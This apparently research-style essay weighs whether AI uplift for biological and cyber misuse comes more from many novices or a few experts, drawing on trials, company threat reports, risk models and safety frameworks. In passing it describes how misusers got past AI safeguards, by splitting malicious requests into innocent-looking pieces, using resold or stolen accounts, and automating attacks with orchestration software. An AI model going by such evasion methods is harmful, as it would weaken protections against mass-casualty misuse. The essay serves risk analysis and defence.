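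Several of those specialists independently concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One of them cautioned that it may only seem more helpful there because people miss its mistakes outside their own field. The later tests with Mythos 5.1 support this worry. Some of the quantities it gave were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others built on them.

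### Who gained more?

The main results for each group are hard to put on one scale.

| Trial | People and task | Gain over the internet alone | Level reached with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices answering questions | Accuracy about 3.4 times as high | About 17% correct |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices in a lab | Success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
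| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | PhD biologists writing a procedure | Score 1.97 times as high | 5.8 critical failures out of 18 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | PhD biologists writing a procedure | Significantly better | 4.3 critical failures, no complete procedure |

The biologists with Opus 4.5 gained more in percentage points than the novices at a computer, going from about 34% to 67% of the available points, even though the novices have the largest figure in the third column. The tasks and the models also differed, so even a shared measure wouldn't make the comparison fair.

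Of these trials, only OpenAI's gave experts and less trained people the same tasks and compared each group with similar people who had no AI. The estimated gains from AI were larger for the experts, but these results could easily be due to chance, and the less trained group had studied some biology. Nobody has published a similar comparison with a recent model.

The evidence is more consistent on how well each group performs with AI. Trained biologists probably get closer to a workable plan than novices do with the same AI, because they catch more of its errors and know what to ask. The gap between specialists and other biologists may already be small. It is much less clear how far experts are ahead of complete novices, because the two groups have rarely done the same task.

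Graders judged none of the plans in the controlled trials fully workable. For novices, the laboratory evidence is also fairly reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so about current ones now that we know how much of the failure came from bad advice. For trained biologists, the only reassuring evidence is the flaws that graders found in written plans. Someone with laboratory experience might notice and fix some of those flaws while doing the work, just as a programmer fixes code that doesn't run.

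### The missing laboratory trial with experts

A wet-lab trial could test that, but the two published trials and Anthropic's 2024 pilot covered only novices or very basic tasks. Hong and colleagues think experts may benefit more than their participants did, because experts can write more precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. They cite recent demonstrations in which AI systems worked successfully with trained researchers. But experts could instead benefit less. Experienced programmers took longer with AI on code they knew well, and a biologist repeating a familiar technique may also gain little.

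METR gives several reasons why trials with experts are harder to run. Experts are scarcer and busy. Success is also harder to define, because an expert may complete a standard task even without AI, which leaves no room for improvement, while a new research problem has no known answer to grade against. A trial that asks skilled people to do new work with possible harmful uses also needs much stricter oversight than one with undergraduates and a harmless virus.

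Money is a smaller obstacle to these trials than one might expect. The trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, and most of that would have been the same if the researchers had tested another model as well. But the trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. It also wants researchers to start piloting designs for experts now, and Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students.

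A trial can use fewer experts if it compares each expert's performance with and without AI, because differences between people then largely cancel out. Each expert does two tasks of similar difficulty, one of which is randomly chosen to be done with AI. METR used much the same design with its 16 programmers. Zhang and colleagues did too with their ten non-scientists, but they assigned AI in a fixed pattern rather than at random.

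The saving can be large. Suppose results vary between people with a variance of σ², and *N* people take part. If half of them have AI and half don't, the variance of the estimated gain is 4σ²/*N*. If everyone does one task each way, it is:

2σ²(1 − *r*)/*N*

Here *r* is the correlation between a person's results on the two tasks. If *r* is 0.6, the variance is 0.8σ²/*N*, a fifth of what it was. A trial with 20 experts who each do two tasks would then be as precise as one with 100 experts who each do one.

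Testing each expert both with and without AI works less well in a laboratory than at a desk. Two tasks of several weeks each are a lot to ask of a working scientist, and any difference in difficulty between the tasks adds noise. Experts who start with AI may also use what they learned from it in the second task, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. Half of the experts should start without AI so that researchers can check whether the order matters.

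Time is probably a better measure than success for tasks that experts can already do. Giving each expert one task from their own specialty and one from a neighbouring field would also help. Experts should gain more on the unfamiliar task if AI mostly fills gaps in knowledge, and more on the familiar one if benefiting from AI depends mostly on spotting its mistakes.

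## Who has misused AI in practice, amateurs or skilled people?

Both amateurs and skilled people have misused AI, but in the most serious recorded cases, most users already had relevant skills, equipment or access. AI gave them expertise they lacked, or let a few people do the work of many. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies, which investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and publish some of what they find. These records show what people do outside an experiment, but they have no control group.

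### 832 banned accounts

The largest record concerns cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The total measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack was to succeed.

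Anthropic rated these users' "technical sophistication" as one part of the risk score, based on their activity on Claude and other intelligence about them. Nobody tested their skills. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the analysis, reports that the users rated least skilled applied AI to about 16 techniques on average, and those rated most skilled to about 20.

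That is a small gap, and Guru and colleagues note that five years ago a range of 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced group. But the count includes only techniques people used Claude for, and a skilled hacker may do the rest by hand, so the true gap could be larger. The study chose accounts with plenty of detail, which probably excluded many people who tried only one or two things. Trying a technique is also different from succeeding at it, especially for novices, who succeeded less often in ordinary coding sessions with Claude.

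Skill also predicted the rest of the risk score poorly. When Guru and colleagues removed the skill rating from the score, the rating's correlation with the remainder was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. Mistakes in the skill ratings would make this link look weaker than it is.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge better detection may explain part of the rise. But they also saw more users of low and medium skill asking for help during live attacks, not just with preparation. Such help was still uncommon over the whole year. About two thirds of the accounts used AI to write malicious software, while only 54 (6.5%) used it to move deeper into a network they had already broken into. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

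### What sets the most dangerous users apart

Guru and colleagues argue that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. Orchestration means building software around the AI so that it can carry out many stages of an attack in a row with little human input. Their main example is a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. It got the maximum risk score of 100 even though it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

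Orchestration is also a skill, though it depends more on experience with AI than on hacking expertise. If it stays hard to learn, the most dangerous users will still be unusually capable. But it may get easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that anyone can now download software that does much of the same job.

### Missing specialists and extra speed

That report, published in September 2026, covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes the most notable cases, not typical ones. In some, AI did the work of specialists the users didn't have, while in others it helped capable groups work faster.

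| Users | What they already had | What AI added |
|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking hacktivist | Strong political motivation; earlier skill unclear | Tools and software for attacks on 42 organisations, at least 14 of which were breached |
| A consultant in Mali | A state intelligence service as a client | Most of the engineering for a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| A weapons group in Yemen | Rocket hardware and experience with it | Guidance software that engineers would normally write |
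| A Russian espionage group | Its own tools and probable state links | Automation of much of its work against more than 20 organisations |
| A Chinese-speaking hacking group | Computing students, one with experience at a security company | Research that continued while the members were away, and about 50 targets |

The hacktivist comes closest to an amateur who gained a dangerous ability. This one person built a search engine for exposing supporters of a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into attackers on a par with advanced hacking groups, but it doesn't establish what the hacktivist could do before using AI. The attacks exploited a previously undocumented flaw, which may mean that the hacktivist was already a good programmer.

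The consultant and the weapons group were not ordinary amateurs. They resemble the near outsiders in the workplace experiments, who knew enough about a job for AI to supply the rest. AI didn't give the consultant access to Mali's phone networks or the Yemeni group its rocket. Even with the software, the group's one known field test seems to have failed, and within hours its members asked Claude to explain the failure.

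Criminals also used AI to work on systems they didn't understand. Anthropic describes several people with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. They often gave the AI a general goal and left the details to it. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Their criminal experience probably still helped them choose victims and get paid.

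AI often helped governments mainly by letting them do more work. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs. The unit shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper but wasn't changing whom governments target.

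The cases show that small groups can now run attacks on a scale that used to require a large team, but few of the people involved were clearly unskilled. Humans still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Anthropic goes further than these cases support when it concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" and that state and non-state groups now differ mainly in what they want.

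### Five cases in biology

The report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. The research could also lead to vaccines or medicines. Anthropic was concerned partly because some projects had military or state backing, and because the users had got around its ban on using Claude in their countries.

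How much the AI helped varied a lot. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about work on bird flu. Anthropic's filters had kept this researcher on its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another case, the much stronger Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the study design. That surely saved time, but the scientist might have designed an equally good study without AI.

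These cases are consistent with the trials in which AI helped PhD biologists write better plans. They also show that trained scientists value such help enough to hide their identities to get it.

The absence of amateurs from the five cases is much weaker evidence. Anthropic picked the cases to illustrate how hard it is to judge research that has both good and bad uses, and a beginner who openly asked for a weapon would not pose that problem. Anthropic also designs its filters to stop novices from getting help with known biological weapons, so a novice's attempt may end at the first refusal. Its search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states would not find an amateur working alone. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

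### What Google and OpenAI have found

Google's records also contain clearer evidence of skilled groups producing more than of amateurs gaining new abilities. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software. The May 2026 issue describes a North Korean group that sent AI thousands of repetitive requests to check known software flaws, which gave the group a larger stock of working attacks than it could practically have managed without AI.

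The same issue reports that criminals had probably used AI to develop a way to exploit a previously unknown flaw, the first such case Google had seen. Google thinks it may have stopped them before they used it. These were prominent cybercriminals, not beginners. Google also thinks AI makes complex attacks easier to attempt, which should help less skilled people, but its most detailed examples involve groups that were already capable.

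Smaller groups seem to be catching up with larger ones. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) reports that one group used AI to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The group had already attacked several widely used software services, so it was skilled, though it had fewer staff and less money than a government.

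OpenAI's conclusions sound quite different from Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that the company had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in every case it had disrupted, according to Scripps News.

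Some of the disagreement may be about the word "new". Being able to make a standard hacking tool is new for a person who couldn't do so before, even though such tools already exist. Anthropic agrees that none of the attacks in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique. It claims that more people can now carry out familiar attacks, which is compatible with evidence that AI hasn't invented new kinds of attack. OpenAI's report is also nearly a year older, and models improved a lot in between.

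Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins starting from the victims, concluded that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from basic human and systemic failures, not from AI. AI misuse was therefore probably a small part of the problem that year. But the two causes can overlap, because an attacker can use AI to find an employee's mistake.

### How detection distorts the picture

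AI companies can describe only the people they catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 amateurs and 200 skilled people misuse a model. The company catches half of the amateurs but only a tenth of the skilled people, who are better at hiding. It bans 400 amateurs and 20 skilled people, so skilled people make up about 5% of the bans but 20% of those misusing the model.

The next year, the company gets better at spotting skilled users and catches and bans 30% of them, or 60 users. Their share of the bans rises to 13%, although the misuse itself hasn't changed. A similar improvement in detection could explain part of the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher.

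Skilled people seem better at hiding what they are doing. Several of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report split their work across many sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose. In an Iranian surveillance case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less well when the user broke the work into small, innocent-looking pieces.

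AI can also make attacks easier to notice. In November 2026, Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, by Russian-speaking hackers. The tools used in such attacks give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). People who hand the whole attack to AI may therefore be easier to catch than experts who use it sparingly.

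Banned accounts probably include too many careless people, while published case studies probably include too many impressive ones. Companies pick the cases that seem most striking or instructive, and these rarely involve amateurs who achieved nothing. We therefore can't use either source to estimate what share of all misuse comes from amateurs.

AI companies can't see some misuse, because anyone with suitable hardware can download a model and run it privately. The surveillance system in Mali ran on local models, so banning the consultant stopped Claude's help with the engineering but did not shut the system down. Attackers also switch between companies' models. Google doesn't think the criminals with the previously unknown flaw used its model, Gemini, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. Someone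 who seems to need only a little help from one company may therefore be getting much more from another.

An account doesn't always have just one user, either. The account behind the one-hour grant application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Other attackers used access keys stolen from legitimate businesses. An investigator who assumed one person did everything on such an account could badly misjudge that person's skill.

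Even for a single user, skill is hard to judge from work that AI helped produce. A beginner who submits good code written by Claude may look like a competent programmer. If AI makes weak users look skilled, skilled people will seem to commit more of the misuse than they do, and the least and most skilled groups will look more alike than they are.

The records also don't show how much AI added, because nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. When Anthropic says that an attack would once have required a team, it is giving an expert judgement, not a measurement. Investigators could compare established groups' attacks from before and after they started using AI, although the groups' members and other tools would have changed too. Investigators can't make even that rough comparison for a novice who used AI in their first attack.

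## Does more danger come from helping many amateurs or a few capable people?

Amateurs would probably be the greater danger if AI could get them through every step of an attack, because they far outnumber experts. If one step stayed almost impossible for amateurs even with AI, most of the danger would still come from the few people who can already do it. Researchers disagree about which case is closer to the truth for biological weapons.

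### The argument from numbers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never use one, but Bostrom expects that hundreds would, out of hatred, for extortion, because of delusions or just to see what happened. Even if a motive is very rare, someone in a large enough population will have it.

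Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets far better at preventive policing and global cooperation. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than half for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

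The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Bostrom compares two technologies that would each let five semi-skilled people make a weapon with a year of work. If the weapon is one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a biological agent that could kill billions, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because a single successful attack would be enough to end it.

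A rough calculation applies this reasoning to AI. Suppose that one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. The United States has about 300 million people without a PhD in biology and about 200,000 with one. That gives 300 ill-intentioned novices and 0.2 such experts, or about a one in five chance that even one such expert exists. One in a million is a guess, but the ratio of 1,500 to 1 holds for any rate, as long as novices and experts are equally likely to want to kill millions.

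The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction steadily easier for small groups, and also warns against relying too much on governance. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because it is technically difficult, and that many people and groups would attempt a catastrophe if the technology were widely available.

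AI may also change how many people attempt an attack. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that al-Qaeda began serious work on anthrax only after US officials had talked publicly about the risk of bioterrorism. A chatbot that made an attack seem easy could therefore lead more people to try, even if it gave them little help.

### Why a few experts might matter more

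Experts will probably get dangerous help from AI before novices do, because they can make use of a less reliable model. If governments and AI companies wait until novices succeed in trials, models as capable as the ones tested may already have been helping experts for a year or more. This is a good reason to test experts early, but it doesn't show that experts pose more danger overall.

Past attackers also often had scientific training. A virologist with a PhD led the biological work of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in 1995. Al-Qaeda's lead scientist was a microbiologist, and the person suspected of sending anthrax letters in the United States in 2001 was a biodefence researcher.

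This history is weaker evidence than it may seem, because untrained people had little hope of succeeding and so little reason to try, which AI could change. Even for those who did try, a degree was not enough. Sandbrink attributes several failures by Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Iraq's weapons programme to gaps in their staff's knowledge or skill. These people resembled the near outsiders who gained a lot from AI in the workplace experiments, so AI may most help attackers who are trained but have specific gaps.

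An expert's attempt is also more likely to succeed, and may do more harm if it does. Whether that can make up for a ratio of 1,500 to 1 depends on how an attack succeeds or fails.

### A chain of steps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assume that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak, and that more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step. In their model, an attack would probably come from one of the powerful few, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

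As an invented example, suppose there are 300 novices and 0.2 experts, as in the rough calculation, and an attack has five steps. AI raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 0.3 to 0.6, and an expert's from 0.8 to 0.9.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ill-intentioned people | 300 | 0.2 |
| Chance of completing all five steps without AI | 0.24% | 33% |
| Chance of completing all five steps with AI | 7.8% | 59% |
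| Chance multiplied by | 32 | 1.8 |
| Expected successes without AI | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Expected successes with AI | 23 | 0.12 |

A novice with AI has a 60% chance of completing each step, so the chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵ = 7.8%. AI doubles the novice's chance at each step, which multiplies the chance of completing all five by 32. An expert with AI is still almost eight times as likely to succeed as a novice with AI. But there are so many more novices that, as a group, they have about 200 times as many expected successes as the experts. An expert's success would have to do about 200 times as much harm as a novice's for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

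The number of steps matters a great deal. The two groups have equal expected successes when the number of steps is:

ln(1,500) / ln(expert's chance per step / novice's chance per step)

Without AI, this gives about 7.5, so novices account for more successful attacks than experts when an attack has up to seven steps, and experts account for more when it is longer. With AI, novices account for more up to 18 steps. The threshold rises because AI makes experts and novices more alike at each step, so it takes more steps for the experts' skill to outweigh the novices' greater numbers.

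### What if one step stays hard?

Suppose instead that AI helps novices with four of the steps, but their chance at the hardest one stays at 1%. Their expected successes with AI are then 0.39 rather than 23, which is still more than the experts' 0.12. If their chance at that step is only 0.1%, their total is 0.04 and experts are the larger danger. The two groups' expected successes are equal when novices' chance at that step is about 0.3%.

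The hardest step also limits how much improving the other steps can raise the total. Even if AI made success at the other four steps certain, a step that novices complete 0.1% of the time would hold their total to 0.3. Sandberg and Nelson similarly conclude that the most difficult step mainly limits an attacker.

The example treats all novices as identical, which understates the danger from the best of them. Suppose half had a 0.9 chance of completing each step and half had a 0.3 chance. The average would still be 0.6, but about 30% of them would complete all five steps instead of 7.8%. Novices in the large laboratory trial also seemed to vary a lot. AI may add most to the danger by helping unusually able and determined novices, whom a trial of average novices would mostly miss.

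People can also try again, so someone with a 30% chance of completing a step has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. But they have to notice that an attempt failed, so a hidden error can do more to stop a novice than an obvious one.

### Is there such a step in biology?

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), biosecurity researcher Michael Montague argues that one step in developing a new agent capable of global catastrophe is tens of thousands or even millions of times harder than the earlier ones. He says this step depends on information from the outside world that neither AI nor better biology could calculate. On this view, only well-resourced groups that intend harm could succeed, and the number of amateurs hardly matters.

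If the step is that hard, the conclusion follows from the arithmetic. But Montague's argument is theoretical and mainly concerns new agents that could devastate the whole world, so it is less reassuring about known agents or smaller attacks.

Experts interviewed for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) generally did not think that any single technical step would stop every attempt. Many described several imperfect barriers, each of which stops some people. If they are right, AI could greatly increase the danger by weakening several barriers at once, even if it removed none of them.

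Lack of laboratory experience may be a weaker barrier than many people assume. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at SecureBio distinguish basic laboratory skills, which people can often learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which can take years. They think the need for this judgement is a real barrier for novices but that some dangerous work may not require it. AI trials could help by reporting which step stopped people, because a success rate for the whole task doesn't show this.

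Even so, a trial can only measure the steps it includes. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* stresses that it is hard to identify the barriers to biological attacks and even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

### An estimate with three groups

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, has made one of the most detailed attempts to answer these questions with numbers. The estimate covers individuals and groups of up to five who might cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti divides people who could afford the equipment into about 150,000 laboratory biologists with PhDs, 20 million graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 200 million others. The last two groups together have about 1,500 people for each biologist in the first, a ratio similar to the one in the rough calculation for the United States.

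Righetti's central guess is that in a given year 0.3 in a million of the PhD biologists would attempt an attack, compared with 0.03 in a million of the science graduates and 0.01 in a million of the others. People without the PhD would still make about 98% of the attempts. But PhD biologists would be much more likely to succeed, so they account for about three quarters of the risk before AI.

The main scenario supposes that AI raises the share of people who could do the laboratory work from 20% to 40% among PhD biologists, from 1% to 11% among science graduates, and from 0.1% to 1% among others. It also supposes that AI doubles how often people without a biology PhD try. Multiplying Righetti's central figures for each group gives the following yearly chances of an epidemic.

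| Group | Before AI | With AI | Share of the added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD biologists | 0.12% | 0.24% | 12% |
| Science graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% | 67% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.21% | 20% |

AI doubles the risk from PhD biologists, but their share of the total risk falls from about 74% to 21%. In Righetti's simulations, the total yearly chance rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and in their median estimates the chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

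The result depends heavily on the assumption that AI helps an extra one in ten science graduates succeed. AI models from mid-2025 fell far short of that in the large laboratory trial, though current models may do better. Nobody has good data on how many people would try. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15% to almost 13%, so the estimate is more useful for comparing assumptions than for predicting how often attacks will happen.

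The estimate also leaves out states and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, so someone who accepted all its numbers could still think capable groups are the greater danger overall. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes an article by Cassidy Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They argue that AI companies concentrate too much on the "lone wolf virus terrorist", which leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

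### More attackers or worse attacks?

The danger depends on how much harm each successful attack does, as well as on how many succeed. Sandbrink distinguishes two ways AI could make biological misuse worse. Language models mainly help more people use existing knowledge. Biological design tools, which learn from biological data and help scientists design proteins or other biological agents, mainly increase the worst harm that the most capable people could do.

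These two changes affect different people. Someone who can't understand or make what a design tool proposes will get little use from it, while a state laboratory may gain little from a chatbot that explains techniques its staff already know. Sandbrink is most concerned about the combination, in which design tools make more harmful weapons possible and language models make them accessible to more people.

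A few experts could do more harm than many novices if they could make new, deadlier weapons. In the five-step example, experts would need to do about 200 times as much harm per success to match the novices. That would be implausible if both groups were making the same weapon, but not if experts could cause a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions while novices could cause only a local outbreak. Righetti uses the same distribution of deaths for every group, but suggests that future work should account for the possibility that more skilled attackers cause deadlier epidemics.

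The distinction between the two kinds of tool has become less clear since Sandbrink wrote in 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life sciences model, lists tests of how well it predicts protein function and troubleshoots laboratory work. Sandbrink had also expected that AI able to do science with little human help could eventually both raise the worst possible harm and lower barriers. A single model may now help novices with familiar work and experts with new work, so each model needs testing for both.

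### What workplace studies can and can't tell us

Workplace experiments make it plausible that AI raises a novice's chance of completing many individual steps, but they don't show that AI would enable novices to complete a long, rare task where errors can go unnoticed.

An attacker needs every step to work. In the five-step example, AI doubles the share of steps a novice gets right, but fewer than 8% of novices complete all five. In customer support and writing, an employer benefits from each extra success, so the large average gains there don't imply similarly large chances of completing an attack.

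Average scores can also rise without more people reaching a high standard. In the patent trial, AI mainly led to fewer weak drafts, which is useful for a law firm but would make little difference in a task where only excellent work succeeds. Trials of dangerous abilities should therefore report how many people finish the whole task and how good the best attempts are.

Feedback can also be slower in dangerous uses. A support agent soon learns whether a customer's problem is solved, and a programmer can run the code, but someone attempting an unfamiliar laboratory task may get no clear sign of an error until much later. They may also have nobody to ask, because approaching a colleague could expose them. Sandbrink notes that secrecy made it hard for the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes to coordinate large teams. AI could ease that problem by letting a smaller team do the work. Trials on single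 workers don't measure this benefit to capable groups.

Attackers may also give up on long tasks. Righetti estimates, from past attacks and surveys of forecasters, that about a third of attackers who put in a month's effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. AI that shortens the work could therefore increase the number who finish, even if it did not improve their skill. But bad advice from AI could waste months and lead more people to quit.

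Workplace results are no more reassuring about experts. The best support agents gained almost nothing from AI on work they already did well, but an expert attacker is likely to face some unfamiliar steps, where AI could help more.

### How companies' rules treat each group

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their rules for biology mostly associate novices with known weapons and experts with new ones, which is close to Sandbrink's distinction between lowering the barriers to misuse and increasing the harm it could do.

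OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. That is closer to Righetti's science graduates than to complete beginners, so a model should reach High before it can help people with no technical background.

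The rule measures help against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Without a fixed baseline, each new model might seem to add only a little to the previous one, even if the total help became very large.

In the same version, the Critical level for biology covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could make a known or new threat from start to finish without human help. The *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. The stricter rule makes sense if the main worry is capable people, who might steal a model or misuse it inside the company before its release.

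Anthropic also has two thresholds. The lower one covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons for people with basic technical training. The higher one covers help with novel weapons that could do much more harm than past catastrophes, for attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for chemical and biological weapons. It covers help that would lead to severe additional harm from attackers with low to medium resources.

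Read literally, OpenAI's two levels and Anthropic's two thresholds might both miss a model that helps trained biologists produce known weapons more reliably but doesn't help novices much or make new weapons possible. In practice, a model that capable would probably also help people with basic training, though perhaps not straight away. Companies can reduce the risk of missing such a model by testing with experts as well as novices.

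AI developers already recognise both dangers in at least some assessments. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that OpenAI identified both "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement" as ways people could misuse ChatGPT Agent, a model the company rated High for biology.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what the model can do, not whom it helps. The company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines the Critical level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra was its first model to reach this level.

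A user's skill matters much less if the model can do the whole attack. In the five-step example, an AI that did every step equally well for everyone would give novices and experts the same chance of success, so the result would depend on the ratio of 1,500 to 1. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) accordingly counts both lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact as cyber risks.

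OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

### Which safeguards fit which danger?

If the main danger comes from many novices, it makes sense to put barriers in front of everyone. AI companies can train models to refuse dangerous requests and block any the models don't refuse. Companies that make DNA can screen orders. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* favours both, along with more government spending on finding and stopping attackers. These barriers are useful even if the most skilled people get past them, because blocking one step for most novices greatly reduces the total danger.

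Such barriers also hinder scientists who have good reasons to do the same work. Companies can reduce this problem by giving verified professionals access to abilities that they withhold from the public. Sandbrink recommended this for scientific AI tools in 2023, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-Rosalind-6 lists "trust-based access" among the model's safeguards.

Whether verified access removes most of the danger depends on who the danger comes from. The table gives the expected number of successful attacks in the earlier five-step example, assuming that the checks confirm people's expertise perfectly but can't detect bad intentions.

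| Who can use the AI | Novices have a 60% chance at every step with AI | One step stays at 0.1% for novices |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 23.4 | 0.16 |
| Verified experts only | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Nobody | 0.79 | 0.07 |

In the middle column, limiting the AI to verified experts prevents about 96% of the attacks, and a complete ban would prevent hardly any more. In the last column, the same limit prevents only about a quarter, because most of the danger comes from people who pass the check. That column also has far fewer attacks in total, so a complete ban would prevent few attacks while denying the AI to every legitimate scientist.

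Verification would work less well in practice because attackers can get around it with stolen access keys, resold accounts or downloadable models. A professional who turns to violence would also pass a qualifications check, as the biodefence researcher suspected of sending the anthrax letters almost certainly would have.

Concern about experts is therefore a reason for safeguards that continue after someone gets access. AI companies can monitor how verified users behave, limit them to the model abilities their work needs, and protect their models from theft. Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some biological laboratories. For states and well-resourced groups, Sandbrink recommends stronger intelligence, law enforcement and norms against biological weapons. Montague goes further and argues against broad access controls, on the grounds that a programme capable of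 a global catastrophe would be large enough for intelligence agencies to detect.

That advice would be risky if Montague is wrong about the hardest step, because small groups might then succeed without leaving such obvious traces. Broad controls would be the worse mistake if Montague is right, because they would burden many scientists and stop very few attackers. Screening DNA orders is useful in either case, since both novices and experts may need to buy materials, though a state that can make its own would avoid the screening.

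Governments can also try to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes doing this through programmes that help people leave violent movements. In the five-step example, halving the number of ill-intentioned people would halve the expected number of attacks from both novices and experts, however hard the hardest step is.
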